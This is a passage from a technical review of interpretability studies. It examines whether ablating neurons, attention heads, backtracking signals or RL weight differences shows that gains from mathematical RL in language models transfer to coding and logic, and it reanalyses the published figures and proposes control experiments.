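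The main ablations don't cover coding or logic puzzles, though both would be easy to add. The 14-billion-parameter SimpleRL model would suit that experiment better than the 7-billion-parameter one, in which Huan and colleagues found little transfer.

### What the 32-point drop contains

Han and colleagues tested arithmetic, logic and code in the same six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

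The 25.9-point average drop mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks, compared with 8 in language, 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Formal reasoning therefore provides 20 × 19 = 380 ways to ablate one task's neurons and test another task in the same domain, while the other three domains together provide only 200. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be 19.1 points.

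Within formal reasoning, the average drop was 32.0 points. It's tempting to read this as the damage that removing arithmetic neurons does to code and logic, but most of the pairs behind it are of other kinds:

| Source of the neurons | Tested on | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (9 tasks) | other arithmetic tasks | 72 |
| Code and algorithms (7 tasks) | other code tasks | 42 |
| Logic (4 tasks) | other logic tasks | 12 |
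| Arithmetic | code | 63 |
| Arithmetic | logic | 36 |
| Code | arithmetic | 63 |
| Logic | arithmetic | 36 |
| Code or logic | the other of the two | 56 |

126 pairs compare tasks of the same kind, such as "132 − 129" and the same type of problem written out in words. Only 99 pairs go from arithmetic to code or logic, and Han and colleagues do not report separate averages for these.

The published average still sets some limits. If $W$ is the average drop for the 126 pairs of the same kind and $X$ is the average for the other 254, then:

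$$\frac{126\,W + 254\,X}{380} \approx 32.0$$

This is approximate because some models were not accurate enough on every task to be included. If $W$ were 60 points, $X$ would be about 18. For $X$ to be as low as 3 points, roughly the drop outside formal reasoning, $W$ would have to be about 90. That seems too high for neurons chosen on a different task, so arithmetic, code and logic probably share some important neurons.

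But the average doesn't establish that removing arithmetic neurons harms code and logic. If the drop were zero for all 99 of those pairs, an average drop of 43 points across the other 281 would still produce the published figure. That one-sided pattern would be surprising, since removing shared neurons should usually harm both tasks, but only separate figures for the 99 pairs could rule it out.

Some of the "code" tasks are also close to arithmetic. Two of the seven contain no program and ask the model to sort numbers or fill a gap in a number sequence. Another asks for the result of a loop that multiplies numbers, and a fourth includes short functions with steps such as `y=x*4`. The other three mostly involve choosing an item from a list, comparing a score with a threshold, or handling strings and variables. A drop on these three after ablating arithmetic neurons would be much better evidence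 for shared reasoning than a drop on the loop.

The way Han and colleagues selected neurons may add to the overlap. They scored each neuron only at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. A neuron that helps the model write "120" could therefore rank highly for both a multiplication and a program that prints 120. This is less of a problem for the logic tasks because their answers are words or formulas.

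The design gives good evidence that formal tasks don't simply fail whenever the model loses neurons that matter for something else. When Han and colleagues ablated neurons chosen for language, physical or social reasoning, formal reasoning fell by an average of only 1.9 points. This comparison serves much the same purpose as ablating a set chosen for factual recall.

Similar wording doesn't fully explain the grouping either. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by shared neurons, the clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level. Clustering by prompt similarity reached at most 0.39. In GPT-2 small, which solves most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks, the neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the kinds of reasoning. These checks support a division into four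 domains, but they don't show what arithmetic and code, which fall in the same domain, have in common.

Selectivity also depends on how many neurons one removes. Han and colleagues varied this number in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The averages below weight the four domains equally.

| Share of neurons ablated | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
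| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Removing 5% of neurons still does more damage within the domain than outside it, but the ratio falls from 13 to 2.6. Removing a math gain set that large would harm almost everything, so the experimenter would need precise controls to detect an effect specific to coding.

Besides lacking a comparison with base models, the tests were limited to tasks with short answers that the model had to give immediately. Models trained with mathematical RL usually write out a solution first, so these tests might miss neurons that keep a long solution on track.

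### Heads for the steps of a deduction

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* starts with a logic task in which models were given a list of facts and rules, such as "if A then B", and wrote out a deduction. The models were least certain at three decisions in each step: which known fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

For each decision, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which a changed fact or rule called for a different choice. They copied one head's activity at a time from the original run into the altered run and measured how far this restored the original choice. In most models, they then selected the five best heads per decision for reading the relevant information and the five best for making the decision. Across three decisions, this gives up to 30 heads, or about 3% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For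 phi-4, a larger model, they used eight heads of each type.

Zeroing all of these heads reduced the share of correct steps on artificial puzzles to nearly zero in every model. Zeroing the same number of random heads in the same layers did far less harm. Zeroing the original heads also lowered scores on two existing logic benchmarks, where phi-4 scored 35.0% and 41.0%, close to chance.

Formatting errors didn't cause the collapse. In one example, phi-4 kept the required layout and copied each new conclusion into its running list of known facts, but the conclusions were wrong. Both strict and lenient graders would have marked such an answer as a reasoning failure.

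The control task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, zeroing the heads for one decision did little harm, about as much as zeroing random heads. It did more harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Zeroing the heads for all three decisions hurt MMLU more than zeroing those for one, but much less than it hurt logic. The researchers suggest that the heads for the other decisions can act as backups when only one group is missing. They acknowledge that zeroing may itself cause some of the damage.

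MMLU is a limited control here because half of the ablated head types read information from the prompt, while many MMLU questions depend more on what the model already knows. In one of the failures on prompts in ordinary English, the model could no longer read the facts it had been given. A model writing code also has to read the programmer's instructions and refer back to them repeatedly, so these heads could matter for coding without doing any logic. Phi-4 could still copy its own conclusions, which suggests that not all retrieval had failed. A task such as turning a long table into sentences would help measure how much retrieval was lost.

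The study has no mathematics or coding benchmark, and its heads were chosen for logic in general rather than for an improvement from RL. They would still be useful in a reverse ablation, which would remove them from a model trained with RL on mathematics. If this eliminated the model's gain in mathematics without hurting performance on the table task, that would be good evidence for shared reasoning.

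### Removing a habit that RL made common

Models trained by RL often write "wait" or "actually" partway through a solution and then try another approach. This *backtracking* may explain some of their improvement, and it could plausibly help with mathematics, coding and logic.

*Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing the internal signal behind these interruptions cut their frequency roughly in half without changing accuracy. The result held in several model families, for both mathematical and other reasoning. Selecting components by how much RL changed them can therefore mislead, because a component can affect how a model writes in every domain without affecting its answers.

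The title overstates this result, because half of the backtracking remained, and that half might be the part that matters. A small benefit could also be hard to detect. If backtracking corrects 6 answers in every 100 and the intervention prevents half of those corrections, accuracy would fall by 3 points. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 1,300 problems if the intervention changed whether the answer was correct on 15% of them.

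This also bears on the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who removed 75% of a mathematical gain by undoing a shift towards thinking mode. The shift had lengthened the answers and increased the number of expressions such as "wait". If backtracking itself contributes little, the extra length may account for more of the gain than these expressions do. This is only one possible way to reconcile the two results, because the interventions also differ in other ways.

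Most of the components for backtracking seem to predate RL. In the one model the researchers mapped in detail, the base model already had three of the four parts: one that detects when a change of course may be needed, one that evaluates whether the solution is going well, and one that produces the interrupting word. RL added the fourth, a gate that combines the first two. The gate was diffuse, and the researchers could recover it only by intervening on many directions in the residual stream at once.

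In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in the activity of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that reliably causes backtracking when added to the activity of a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They conclude that fine-tuning partly repurposed a direction already in the base model.

If mathematical RL usually works like this, ablating the parts that existed before RL would still harm the behaviour in the RL model. In the base model, the same parts might serve other functions or have very little effect. A gain score would rightly count them as part of the mathematical gain if the RL model depended on them more than the base model did.

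### Moving the weights that RL changed

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, worked with the difference in weights between two models rather than with components. They took two versions of Qwen2.5, one trained on GSM8K by supervised fine-tuning and the other trained further on the same problems with GRPO. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's gives a *reasoning vector*:

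$$v = \theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}$$

Adding this vector to the weights of the standard instruct model improved the 1.5-billion-parameter version from 45.1% to 47.7% on GSM8K and from 54.9% to 57.1% on HumanEval. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 76.8% to 79.3% on HumanEval. In a separate comparison, a vector from RL on code raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.1 points, and the mathematics vector raised HumanEval accuracy by 1.8 points.

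These coding gains are too small to support firm conclusions. A gain of 2.2 points on HumanEval is fewer than four of its 164 problems, and Zbeeb and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with sampled answers. They report larger gains when they also told the model to think step by step, but they did not give the unmodified model that instruction, so some of the extra improvement may come from the prompt.

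The smaller model's score on five tasks from BigBenchHard, a reasoning benchmark, rose from 6.7% to 16.9%. Three of the tasks are multiple-choice, and guessing on those alone would give an overall score of about 11%, so the original model was probably failing to answer in a form that the grader could read. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than transfer to logic. The larger model started at 27.3% and gained only 0.9 points.

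Subtracting the vector is closer to an ablation. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K to 33.4%, almost 12 points below the starting score. Zbeeb and colleagues see this as evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. But they subtracted it from a model that had never received that round of RL, so they weren't undoing its training. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction might also have lowered accuracy, and they report no such control. They also didn't test coding or logic after subtracting the vector, which would have come closer to showing whether the gains depend on the same changes.

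A closer test would reverse Sun and colleagues' weight swaps, restoring the base model's weights in one group of components at a time, and measure how much of the gain in mathematics and coding disappears. Random groups would serve as controls.

### Using the same circuit more or less

De Varda and colleagues studied transfer between much more similar tasks, from sums in digits to the same sums in words. Their evidence is mostly correlational, but they asked whether a model succeeds on the particular problems where it uses the shared circuit, a question that ablation studies tend to miss.

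For each sum in words, they added up the attribution scores of the top neurons for sums in digits (the numeric circuit), a quantity they call the *loading*:

$$\text{loading}(x) = \sum_{u \in S} \text{attribution}_u(x)$$

Here $S$ is the numeric circuit and $x$ is the problem. A high loading means the circuit contributed strongly to the model's answer. Of the 13 models, 12 were significantly more likely to solve English problems with a higher loading. Models almost always failed when the loading was low, and success was still far from certain when it was high.

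Across models, circuit overlap correlated with accuracy, at 0.75 for the English sums, but differences in model size might explain this. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models might have both more overlap and better accuracy. Comparing problems within one model removes the effect of size. Harder sums could still produce both a low loading and a wrong answer, although the loading predicted success even after de Varda and colleagues accounted for the model's confidence.

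The same measurement would be a useful addition to the ablation test. An experimenter could find the coding problems that a model solves only after mathematical RL and check whether the math gain set has a higher loading on them than on equally hard problems that the model still fails. If it does, ablating the set should mostly undo the new successes. If the loading is the same, it would be harder to connect a general drop in coding performance after ablation with the gain.

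### Where the results conflict

The clearest apparent conflict is over arithmetic and logic. Han and colleagues found large drops within formal reasoning, averaging 32.0 points, while Du and colleagues found that ablating arithmetic features left logical deduction essentially unchanged. But only 36 of the 380 pairs in formal reasoning go from arithmetic to logic. If the drop on all 36 were zero, the other pairs would need to average 35.3 points to give the same overall average, so both results could easily be true.

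The replacement values widen the gap further. When Han and colleagues used mean ablation instead of counterfactual ablation in one of their models, the drop within formal reasoning was only 8 points, close to the likely margin of error in Du and colleagues' logic test.

The two studies also disagree partly because they examined different components. Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were hardly task-specific, whereas the deduction study found heads that mattered much more for logic than for MMLU. The deduction study left out MLP blocks, which made up most of the overlap that Li and Subramani found. It also selected heads using prompts that differed in one fact or rule, so heads that respond only to a prompt's layout should have scored low. In the models where MMLU scores also fell, the two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest.

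The way heads were chosen probably also explains why removing about 30 could destroy deduction, while Bogdan and colleagues removed 128 from a reasoning model with no clear effect. The deduction study chose heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Bogdan and colleagues chose them by the shape of their attention.

| Experiment | Model | What the researchers removed | Tasks tested afterwards | Main missing part |
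|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | after mathematical RL | entries that predict success | mathematics, science, recall | coding and logic |
| Han and colleagues | instruction-tuned | neurons important for each task | 46 short tasks, including code and logic | comparison before and after RL |
| *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* | existing public models | heads for steps of a deduction | logic, MMLU | mathematics and coding |
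| *Backtracking is Decorative* | RL-trained reasoning models | signal for backtracking | mathematical and other reasoning | selection by mathematical gain |
| Zbeeb and colleagues | instruct model | weight difference from RL on GSM8K | GSM8K | coding and logic |
| Du and colleagues | after mathematical RL | arithmetic features | mathematics, logical deduction | coding |
| Chen and colleagues, CircuitLens | base and RL | heads for hard mathematics | mathematics | coding and logic |

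The experiments agree most strongly that much of the important machinery existed before RL. The heads in CircuitLens were already essential to the base model, and the base model in the backtracking study already had most of the backtracking machinery. In both cases, RL's additions were small or diffuse. Ablating the components that matter most for mathematics in an RL model is therefore likely to remove mostly machinery that predates RL.
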